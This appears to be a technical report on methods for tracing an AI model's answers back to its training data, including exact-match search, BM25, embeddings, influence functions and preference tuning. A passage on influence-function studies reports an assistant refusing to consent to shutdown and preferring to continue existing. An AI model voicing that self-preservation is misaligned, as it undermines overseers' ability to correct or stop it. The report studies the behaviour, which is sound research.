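Later training can also hide part of the effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models that predict the properties of proteins. For virus proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results was 0.116 lower for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one. After both models had trained further on the same mixture of viral and other data, the gap was 0.063, so comparing only the finished models would have missed almost half of the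 original difference.

Tests on small models may underestimate a filter's effect on large ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with model size. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, that fraction fell to less than one seven-thousandth.

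Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered models. A data filter and later tuning can therefore interact, and separating their effects takes four models, as in the housing example. A filter's effect can also depend on the other training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out text about AI improved models' behaviour only marginally once positive examples of AI behaviour had been added to the data.

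It is unclear how far this applies to a slanted answer about rent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters work well on precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, and less well on general tendencies. In earlier studies they discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. A leaning toward rent caps resembles a tendency more than a fact, so removing articles in favour of caps might change it much less than one would expect from the biology scores.

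## Searching the training data for matching text

To test whether articles in favour of rent caps caused the assistant's slant, a researcher must first find those articles among billions of documents. OLMoTrace, a public tool from Ai2, searches the entire training data of Ai2's open OLMo models. It highlights phrases in an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

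Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B Instruct. About 1.6 billion of those tokens come from post-training, so the tool can also find text that Ai2 used for fine-tuning and preference tuning.

### Five steps from an answer to its documents

1. The software splits the answer into tokens and finds every span (an unbroken run of tokens) that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end partway through a word. The software drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
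2. It keeps the spans that are least likely to match by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To choose them, it looks up how common each token is in the training data and multiplies these frequencies together.
3. For each of these spans, it fetches up to ten passages that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and it merges passages that come from the same document.
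5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a keyword score that compares each one with the user's question and the answer, and uses colour to mark how relevant they are.

Multiplying the token frequencies in the second step favours long or unusual spans, because lower scores rank higher. A span of four tokens that each make up 1% of the training data scores $10^{-8}$, while a span of two tokens that each appear once in 100,000 tokens scores $10^{-10}$, so the shorter span ranks higher. When Liu, Blanton and colleagues ranked spans by length instead, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant fell from 64% to 57%.

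Merging overlapping spans can mislead users. Suppose one document contains "rent caps protect tenants" and another contains "protect tenants from eviction". The tool could then highlight "rent caps protect tenants from eviction" as a single match, although no document contains the whole phrase. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) describe this flaw. Their version of the tool, SimpleTrace, merges two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the data.

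### How the index finds the longest match

OLMoTrace searches the training data with infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe in *Infini-gram*, because reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long. Infini-gram's index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text from that position to the end (the suffix).

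If the entire training data were "to be or not to be", it would have six suffixes:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. The index stores these numbers and one copy of the text. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in neighbouring rows, so the software can count them by finding the first and last. "To be" begins rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice.

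Suppose an answer contains "to be kind". The software finds where this phrase would go in the list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. The phrase would go after "to be", which is shorter, and before "to be or not to be", because "kind" comes before "or" in the alphabet. Neither neighbour begins with "to be kind", so the phrase doesn't occur in the data.

The same lookup gives the longest match. In a sorted list, the suffix that shares the longest beginning with the phrase must be next to the place where the phrase would go. Both neighbours begin with "to be", which is therefore the longest match, and the software doesn't need to search separately for "to" and "to be".

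OLMoTrace repeats the lookup from every token in the answer. Starting from "be", it finds that the longest match is "be", which it drops because it lies inside "to be". Starting from "kind", it finds no match.

The real index sorts token numbers instead of words and needs seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the position. Ai2 divides it into 12 parts. A lookup takes about 40 halving steps in each part, with two disk reads per step, which makes

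$$40\times 2\times 12=960$$

disk reads for each token of the answer. Ai2's disks can perform 80,000 reads per second, so a 458-token answer should take about 5.5 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations whose answers averaged that length, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The machine had 64 virtual processors and no GPUs, the chips that usually run language models.

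### How relevant the documents are

Many of the documents are only loosely related to the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for a direct match. A score of 2 means that the document is on the right topic but has a slightly different context or is too specific. Top-ranked documents averaged 1.82, and about 63% of them scored at least 2. The top five averaged 1.50.

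A human expert rated an earlier version of the tool slightly higher than GPT-4o did, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the tool's settings, so the final scores may be a little too high.

In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) give an example of irrelevant matches. They asked OLMo 2 32B about vicarious trauma, which people can develop by helping trauma victims. The model wrote that such trauma can "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace's top documents included one about nicotine and caffeine and another about perfectionism. Both contained part of the model's sentence, but neither could confirm the claim about trauma.

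### Which models the tool covers in 2026

OLMoTrace launched with three OLMo models, and Ai2 has since extended it to the Olmo 3 family. Willison quotes the announcement that Olmo 3 "integrates with OlmoTrace" (Ai2's current spelling). Ettinger and colleagues later made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing reinforcement learning on the same dataset, so an index of the original model's data should cover the new model too. It is unclear whether the tool will cover Olmicro, a set of small research models that Ai2 announced on 30 November 2026.

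The method appears unchanged. In July 2026, Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* still described the tool as powered by infini-gram, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues wrote in November that it finds only exact matches.

Researchers can also build their own index because the training data is public. Barmina and colleagues indexed Olmo 3's pretraining data, which took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and 52 terabytes of disk space. They had to reconstruct OLMoTrace from its description because Ai2 had published only part of the code. Searching the index for 64 passages took 141 seconds with the reconstruction and 7.4 seconds with SimpleTrace.

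### Keywords and meaning

Exact matching can easily miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each method's score was the average of one divided by the true source's rank in the results. OLMoTrace scored higher than another method on passages of seven tokens, but 30 to 45 percentage points lower on passages longer than 15 tokens. The renamed variables had broken the text into short pieces that also occurred in many other programs.

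BM25 is less strict because it ignores word order. OLMoTrace uses it only to rank documents that exact matching has already found, but it can also search a whole collection. For a query $q$ and a document $d$, the usual formula is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the document, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words. The document's length is $|d|$, the average length is $\bar{\ell}$, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents get a lower score for the same number of matching words. BM25 can find an article that uses "rent", "caps" and "tenants" in any order, but not one that uses only the phrase "limits on what landlords may charge". Researchers also use BM25 as the baseline that influence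 estimates should beat.

Search by meaning can find that article. An embedding model, separate from the model under study, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the answer's. If the embedding model handles several languages, the results can include translations. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes what this kind of search measures as "coarse topic similarity". Articles for and against rent caps could therefore both rank highly.

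Which of the two works better depends on the task. Ruckdeschel and colleagues compare published scores for how well each method ranks its first ten results, with 1 being perfect. Contriever, an embedding model, scored 0.329 on financial questions, and BM25 scored 0.236. On finding arguments about disputed topics, which is closer to the rent question, Contriever scored 0.204 and BM25 0.367.

These tests used collections far smaller than a model's training data. Ruckdeschel and colleagues believe that traditional search methods don't scale to that much data, but Yoneda and colleagues consider both BM25 and embedding search fast enough for a trillion tokens. There is no public BM25 index of that size on which to test these claims.

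Newer tools try to extend suffix-array search beyond exact matches. SoftMatcha 2 accepts similar words and small insertions or deletions, so a search for "gold medal" can also find "bronze medals". It searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95% of queries. InfiniSearch has a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma". It looks up combinations of these terms in infini-gram, then ranks the documents by meaning.

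For the trauma answer, the best document from OLMoTrace ranked only about 85th on average among InfiniSearch's results. This comparison covers only one answer, and it favours InfiniSearch because InfiniSearch's own ranking model scored relevance.

| Method | What counts as a match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (OLMoTrace) | The same tokens in the same order | Paraphrases and translations |
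| Soft (SoftMatcha 2) | Similar words in the same order | Passages with a different structure |
| Keyword (BM25) | Shared words, especially rare ones | Synonyms and translations |
| Meaning (embeddings) | Similar content | Exact wording, and often which side a text takes |

Exact matching can't link a text to its translation, which can distort research findings. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages and concluded that different languages draw on different parts of the training data. Exact matching would tend to produce this result anyway, because an answer in one language mostly matches documents in that language. If the model had learned a moral principle from English text and expressed it in another language, the search would not have found the English source.

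None of these methods can find the source of a skill that the model learned from many documents. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used gradients to estimate which documents supported Olmo 3 7B's social reasoning. The scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. Making the model forget high-scoring literature documents harmed its social reasoning more than making it forget random ones. A habit of dismissing objections to a policy might also come from many documents, in which case a search would find no single source.

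### Why a match is not a cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer, or as evidence or citations for it. They suggest as a rule of thumb that overlapping text probably influenced the answer, but they do not test this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes OLMoTrace as more of a retrieval tool than an attribution method.

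OLMoTrace does not use the model's weights, so it would find the same matches if a person had written the answer. Human writing also contains many matches. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with 360 billion tokens of other text, from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the ones being tested. For the median token, the six tokens before it occurred together somewhere in that text, so short matches are normal even when nobody has copied anything.

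If the assistant writes that rent caps "protect tenants from sudden increases", the search might return an article in which an economist quotes the phrase to reject it.

A match can still help a researcher decide what to test next. When OLMo 2 solved a competition mathematics problem, OLMoTrace found one line of the model's calculation in the post-training data. If distinctive phrases from the rent answer appeared only in the preference data, that would be a good reason to test preference tuning first.

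### What a closed provider would need

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could offer the same kind of search, but it would have to build an index of its own training data. That index should cover only the text that the model was trained on. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the smaller mix they selected from it for pretraining. An index of the whole pool could return documents that Olmo 3 was not trained on. The company would also need a separate index of post-training data for each model that was post-trained differently.

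The company would also need rules about what to show. OLMoTrace displays 80 tokens around a match, or 500 on request, and often gives the original web page's address. A closed provider may be unable to do this because of privacy or copyright. Even if each passage is short, a researcher could recover a whole document by searching for the last words of one passage to get the next. The company could instead return only the number of matches, the kind of source and the stage of training.

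A search service like this needs the training data and the text of an answer, but not the model's weights. It could run on ordinary servers, separate from the model, and researchers could paste in answers from the public chatbot. The company could therefore offer it to people who have only black-box access to the model.

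## Influence functions: estimating which training examples changed an answer

An influence function uses gradients from the finished model to estimate whether its answer about rent caps would change if it were retrained without a suspect article. Actually retraining a large model without each such article would take far too much computation. The statistician Frank Hampel described the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

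### What if an example had counted slightly less?

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over $N$ examples as small as possible. For text, the loss is minus the log-probability, so a low loss means that the model gives the text a high probability. Suppose that one example, $z$, counts slightly more or less than the others. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

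Setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/N$ is the same as adding a second copy of $z$, and setting it to $-1/N$ is the same as removing $z$.

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the best weights $\theta^*$ are at the bottom of a valley, where the average loss has no slope in any direction. The extra term tilts the valley by $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, so the lowest point moves. If it moves by $\Delta\theta$, the slope of the original average changes by about $H\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how much the slope for each weight changes when any of the weights moves. At the new lowest point the two slopes cancel out, which gives

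$$\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

To get from the weights to an answer $q$, one multiplies this by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. That gradient is $-\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$, so the minus signs cancel. The answer's log-probability therefore changes by about $\varepsilon$ times

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

which is the influence of $z$ on $q$.

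The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ describes how training on the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts that push into a movement, which is small for weights that strongly affect the loss on the rest of the data and can be large for weights that few other examples depend on. The gradient $\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$ describes how the movement affects the answer. The score is close to zero if the example and the answer depend on different weights, even if both are about rent.

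A positive score means that adding another copy of the example would make the answer more likely, and removing the example would make the answer less likely. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula because they measure the change in the answer's loss, which has the opposite sign.

The formula also works for other quantities that change smoothly with the weights. For the rent question, the log-odds of a verdict for rent caps versus one against them would be better than the log-probability of the whole answer. Ordinary writing about housing probably makes both verdicts more likely, and most of that effect cancels out in the log-odds.

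### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the training data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is the squared distance $(\theta-z)^2$. The best value of $\theta$ is the mean, 5. At that point the loss on the example 9 has a slope of $2(5-9)=-8$, and the average loss has a curvature of 2. To remove the 9, set $\varepsilon=-1/3$:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-8)=-1.33$$

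In fact the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true change is −2. The formula falls short because it uses the curvature of all three examples, but only two remain to hold the estimate in place. In general it predicts a change of $(\theta^*-z)/N$, and the true change is $(\theta^*-z)/(N-1)$. The gap therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. If the data contain equal numbers of 2s, 4s and 9s, removing a single 9 has these effects:

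| Examples | Predicted change | True change | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.3333 | −2.0000 | 33% |
| 30 | −0.1333 | −0.1379 | 3.3% |
| 300 | −0.01333 | −0.01338 | 0.33% |

This error is negligible for one document among hundreds of millions, but it can become large when a researcher estimates the effect of removing a large share of the data at once.

An example's score is positive if it pulls the estimate toward the query and negative if it pulls the estimate away. With the same numbers and a query of 6, the slope of the query's loss is $2(5-6)=-2$, and the influence of the 9 is $(-2)\times\tfrac12\times(-8)=8$, because the 9 pulls the estimate up toward 6. The 4 and the 2 pull it down, and their scores are −2 and −6. The three scores add up to zero, as they always do when training has reached the minimum, so every answer that has supporting examples also has opposing ones.

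### Making the Hessian small enough to use

Large language models don't fully meet the assumptions of the derivation. Many sets of weights can be equally good, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal so that the inverse always exists. The score then estimates how the finished weights would shift if training gave the example extra emphasis while a penalty kept the model close to its present state. Researchers dispute how well this predicts the effect of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report poor results in most settings in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language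 Models?*

The matrix is also enormous, with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Older methods avoid building it by estimating the product of its inverse and the query's gradient through repeated small corrections, often thousands per answer. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of the matrix for each layer. It approximates each block as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices (every entry of one multiplied by the whole of the other). One matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The software can then invert the two small matrices instead of the full block.

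For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this replaces $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries with 285 million. The eigenvalue correction then remeasures the curvature along each direction of the approximation, adding one number per weight. In total, the approximation stores 5.25 numbers per weight, so it can take up several times as much memory as the layer itself.

Once the curvature is available, the software must still compute a gradient for every training document. Grosse and colleagues estimated that doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining itself, and would have to be repeated for each new answer. They tried two ways to reduce the computation. First, they scored only the 10,000 passages that ranked highest in a keyword search similar to BM25. Second, they compressed the answers' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, which lets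 the software compute each document's gradient, compare it with all the answers, and discard it.

### Storing gradients as fingerprints

Later methods store each document's gradient so that tracing a new answer doesn't require another pass over the data. A full gradient contains one number per weight, so for an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per number, each document's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, or fingerprint. This approximately preserves how closely two gradients align, so TRAK can compare fingerprints instead of full gradients. It can also estimate the curvature from the fingerprints, using only a small matrix.

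LoGra compresses a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately before combining them, so it never builds the full gradient. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which uses the same two-sided compression and adds three corrections. It divides each part of the gradient by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded. It gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, because these mostly reflect the format of the question. Finally, it scales all fingerprints to the same length, because long documents tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for almost any query.

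### Following the training run

A model may learn a common fact early in training, and documents that state it then produce very small gradients. A method that uses only the finished model can miss those documents. TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC use information from earlier in training.

TracIn estimates how much training on example $z$ affected the loss on $q$ by adding up $\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$ over several checkpoints. A training step on $z$ moves the weights against its gradient, which lowers the loss on $q$ roughly in proportion to this product. TracIn needs no Hessian, but it ignores how later training might strengthen or undo the effect.

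SOURCE accounts for later training by dividing the run into a few segments. It treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each segment and calculates how much of an example's effect remains at the end of the run. MAGIC avoids this approximation by saving intermediate states during training, then working backward through every step to calculate how the final loss on the answer depends on each example's weight in training.

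MAGIC must reproduce the original run exactly, including the order of the data. Its first version saves little to disk and recalculates the missing states, which takes extra computation. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that avoids this by saving more states. The number of saved states grows with the square root of the run's length, so a run four times as long needs about twice as many.

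All the methods need the training documents and the answer under study. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Further inputs | Passes over the documents | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | None | Two over a sample for the curvature, then one per batch of answers | Final one |
| TRAK, LoGra | None | One, reusable for new answers | Final one |
| TrackStar | Typical gradient sizes from training | One, reusable for new answers | Final one |
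| TracIn | None | One per checkpoint | Several |
| SOURCE | Curvature estimate for each checkpoint | One per checkpoint, plus samples for the curvature | A few |
| MAGIC | Exact data order and training settings | One training run, then one backward run per answer | Many, saved during the run |

The requirements in the last column limit what outsiders can do even with open models. The developers of Llama and Qwen release only final weights. Quirke and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use SOURCE and MAGIC on these models only to trace fine-tuning they do themselves.

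### The first studies of large language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In most of their experiments, they scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, using only the multilayer perceptron weights, which make up most of each model.

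No single passage explained an answer. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 for the eight answers the study examined in detail. However, in the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages still accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer.

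The connection between the influential passages and the answer also became more abstract as the models grew. In one answer, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about Israeli coalition politics and the history of American bishops. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks why its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. An exact-match search like OLMoTrace could have found the passages that shared words with the answer but would probably have missed those related by theme.

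*Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a test in which the team translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had most influenced the original answer also influenced the translations, and the effect was much stronger in larger models.

Influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. For a prompt about who the first US president was, a text that names Washington before saying he was the first president would therefore have almost no influence.

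Grosse and colleagues usually left a passage out of their published examples if nearly all of its score came from a few tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether these passages were errors or real influences. They analysed pretrained models, although fine-tuned assistants had produced many of the answers. The scores therefore cover how pretraining made an answer possible, but not any effect of preference data on which answer the assistant gave.

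*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, it estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

The most influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of these questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced one mathematics problem tended to influence others of the same type. Many of the top documents showed how to solve such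 problems, using formulas or code.

This suggests that the models had learned methods for solving the problems instead of recalling solutions. But the study covered only easy mathematics, and Ruis and colleagues found transfer only between problems of the same type.

Chang and colleagues avoided sampling altogether. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, made a TrackStar fingerprint for each of the 365 million passages, and looked for the sources of 5,415 facts.

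They scored each method in two ways. The first score was one divided by the rank the method gave to a passage that states the fact. For the second, which measured influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the fact's probability rose, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | Finding a passage that states the fact | Rise in the fact's probability |
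|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Embedding search | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| Gradient product, unscaled | 0.003 | 0.04 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding evidence for a fact, but much worse at finding text that made the model more likely to state it. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which may teach the model how sentences of this kind continue. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about films and comics for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

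The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a training step follows the passage's gradient and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. The test also measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which can differ from what the model learned from it the first time.

The study also showed that small tests can be misleading. TRAK scored 0.401 on finding the fact when it ranked the correct sentences alongside 300 unrelated ones, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. Much of TrackStar's advantage came from scaling the gradients to equal length, which TRAK does not do.

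### The tools in 2026

Until recently, few researchers could use these methods on large models because the software was not public. Bergson, a free library from the non-profit EleutherAI, includes the first open versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. On one machine with eight A100 processors, it can compare gradients for models with up to 72 billion weights and run EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion.

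Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a library that can go further. It ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights using four H200 processors, and it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library. These are its speeds on passages of 512 tokens, with compressed gradients:

| Weights in the model | Gradient comparison, passages per second | EK-FAC, passages per second |
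|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 337 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 116 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Methods that follow the training run, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, remain much harder to scale than EK-FAC. Liu, Zhou and colleagues traced 64 test passages to 512 short training passages on a single B200 processor. On GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, MAGIC took 21 minutes and compressed EK-FAC took 15 seconds. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, MAGIC ran out of memory, SOURCE took almost eight hours, and EK-FAC took 50 seconds. On the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, neither MAGIC nor SOURCE could run within the limits of the test, while compressed EK-FAC took about two minutes.

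Quirke and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method closest to MAGIC that a researcher can run, because MAGIC's estimates matched the results of retraining most closely in their tests. One way to make MAGIC feasible is to fine-tune only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They did this with the 7-billion-weight model from *Deep Ignorance* whose developers had removed text related to biological weapons from its training data. After fine-tuning it on 130 million tokens that included such text, they used MAGIC to find which individual tokens had restored the model's knowledge of the subject.

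Bergson can also trace a general behaviour without depending on the wording of a single answer. The researcher has the model write several answers to a prompt, and another model scores each one for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The library then looks for training examples that make the high-scoring answers more likely relative to the low-scoring ones. For the rent question, the score could be how dismissive each answer is of the objections.

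A faster approach is to train a small model to imitate the influence scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) used gradients from a model with 4 billion weights to train an encoder with 68 million. The encoder turns each text into a list of 512 numbers, and texts with similar lists should have a strong influence on each other. The encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra on the original model and 18 times as fast as LoGra on a smaller proxy model.

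In a test of tracing facts, Influcoder placed 46.0% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 49.9% for a method that computes the gradients and 34.9% for BM25. Influcoder took less than eight minutes, including its own training, while the gradient method took 43 minutes. Its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text missing from its training, which would be a serious problem for a corpus as varied as the web. The scores it approximates also leave out the inverse Hessian.

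### What it costs to score a whole corpus

Running text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and computing the gradients takes about four more. For the model and corpus that Chang and colleagues used, this makes

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(160\times10^{9})\approx7.7\times10^{21}$$

operations. A processor that sustained $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 220 days, and 100 of them would need a little over two. Because the model had trained on the corpus twice, this is about half of what its training took.

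The larger Olmo 3 model has four times as many weights and about 37 times as much pretraining text, so computing its gradients would take roughly 150 times as many operations. At the 5.6 passages per second that Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured, EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights would need about 65 years to process 5.9 trillion tokens on four processors, or about three months on 1,000. A long run should go somewhat faster, because their test included one-time set-up work. A large AI company could therefore afford to score everything, but most outside researchers could not.

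Fingerprints save the company from repeating this work for each new answer, but they take a lot of space. With 65,536 numbers of two bytes each for the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, they would fill

$$65{,}536\times2\times(3.2\times10^{9})\approx4.2\times10^{14}$$

bytes, or about 420 terabytes. The index of the text itself, at seven bytes per token, takes about 32. Chang and colleagues' fingerprints for 365 million passages already took 87 terabytes, which works out at nearly four bytes per number. Shorter fingerprints would save space but lose accuracy, and the results for their largest model were still improving at 65,536 numbers.

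Comparing a new answer with every fingerprint also means reading all 420 terabytes, which would take almost 12 hours at 10 gigabytes per second. Many answers can be compared in a single pass, and approximate search can avoid most of the reading. Fingerprints depend on the model's weights, so each new model needs a new set, whereas a text index works for every model trained on the same data.

### What a sample can miss

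Most studies therefore score only part of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues scored 2.5 billion tokens, and Grosse and colleagues scored at least 5 billion. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens would be about 1/2,400 of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

A random sample of this size can reveal a pattern that runs through many documents. If 100,000 forum posts had pushed the model toward rent caps, the sample would contain about 42 of them. If the cause were 20 articles, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of including even one. Ruis and colleagues note that missing such a small group is more of a problem for facts than for reasoning, because a fact depends more heavily on a few particular documents.

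Because a small share of passages has much of the influence, a sample of the corpus will usually miss the most influential ones. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most answers, about 5 million random passages would contain as many highly influential ones as their keyword filter had found. A sample of that size can show what kind of text influenced an answer, but not which individual texts influenced it most.

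The keyword filter reliably finds articles about rent caps but can exclude influential passages that don't share the answer's words. A researcher could score both a random sample and the articles the filter finds, but should report the two separately, because only the random sample can show how influence is spread across the corpus.

With a random sample, the researcher can also estimate the combined effect of a whole category. If the 42 forum posts have an average score of 0.001, all 100,000 would have a combined score of about 100, assuming that their effects add up. This estimate could be far off if the sample misses a few very influential posts.

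## Tracing the effect of preference data

Preference datasets are small enough for a researcher to score every pair rather than a sample. The DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, for example, used about 260,000 pairs of answers. But a pair affects the model only through the contrast between its two answers, and in classic RLHF the pairs train a separate reward model rather than the language model itself.

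### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that the annotator chose and an answer $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r$, called its reward. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

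$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. To train a reward model, the developer minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

which widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

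$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before preference tuning. The KL divergence grows as the two models' output probabilities become more different, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it. The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model can score accurately.

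Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip the reward model. The model that maximises this objective satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Let $d(y)$ be an answer's log-probability under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Putting the expression for $r$ into the reward model's loss then gives the DPO loss:

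$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[d(y_w)-d(y_l)]\bigr)$$

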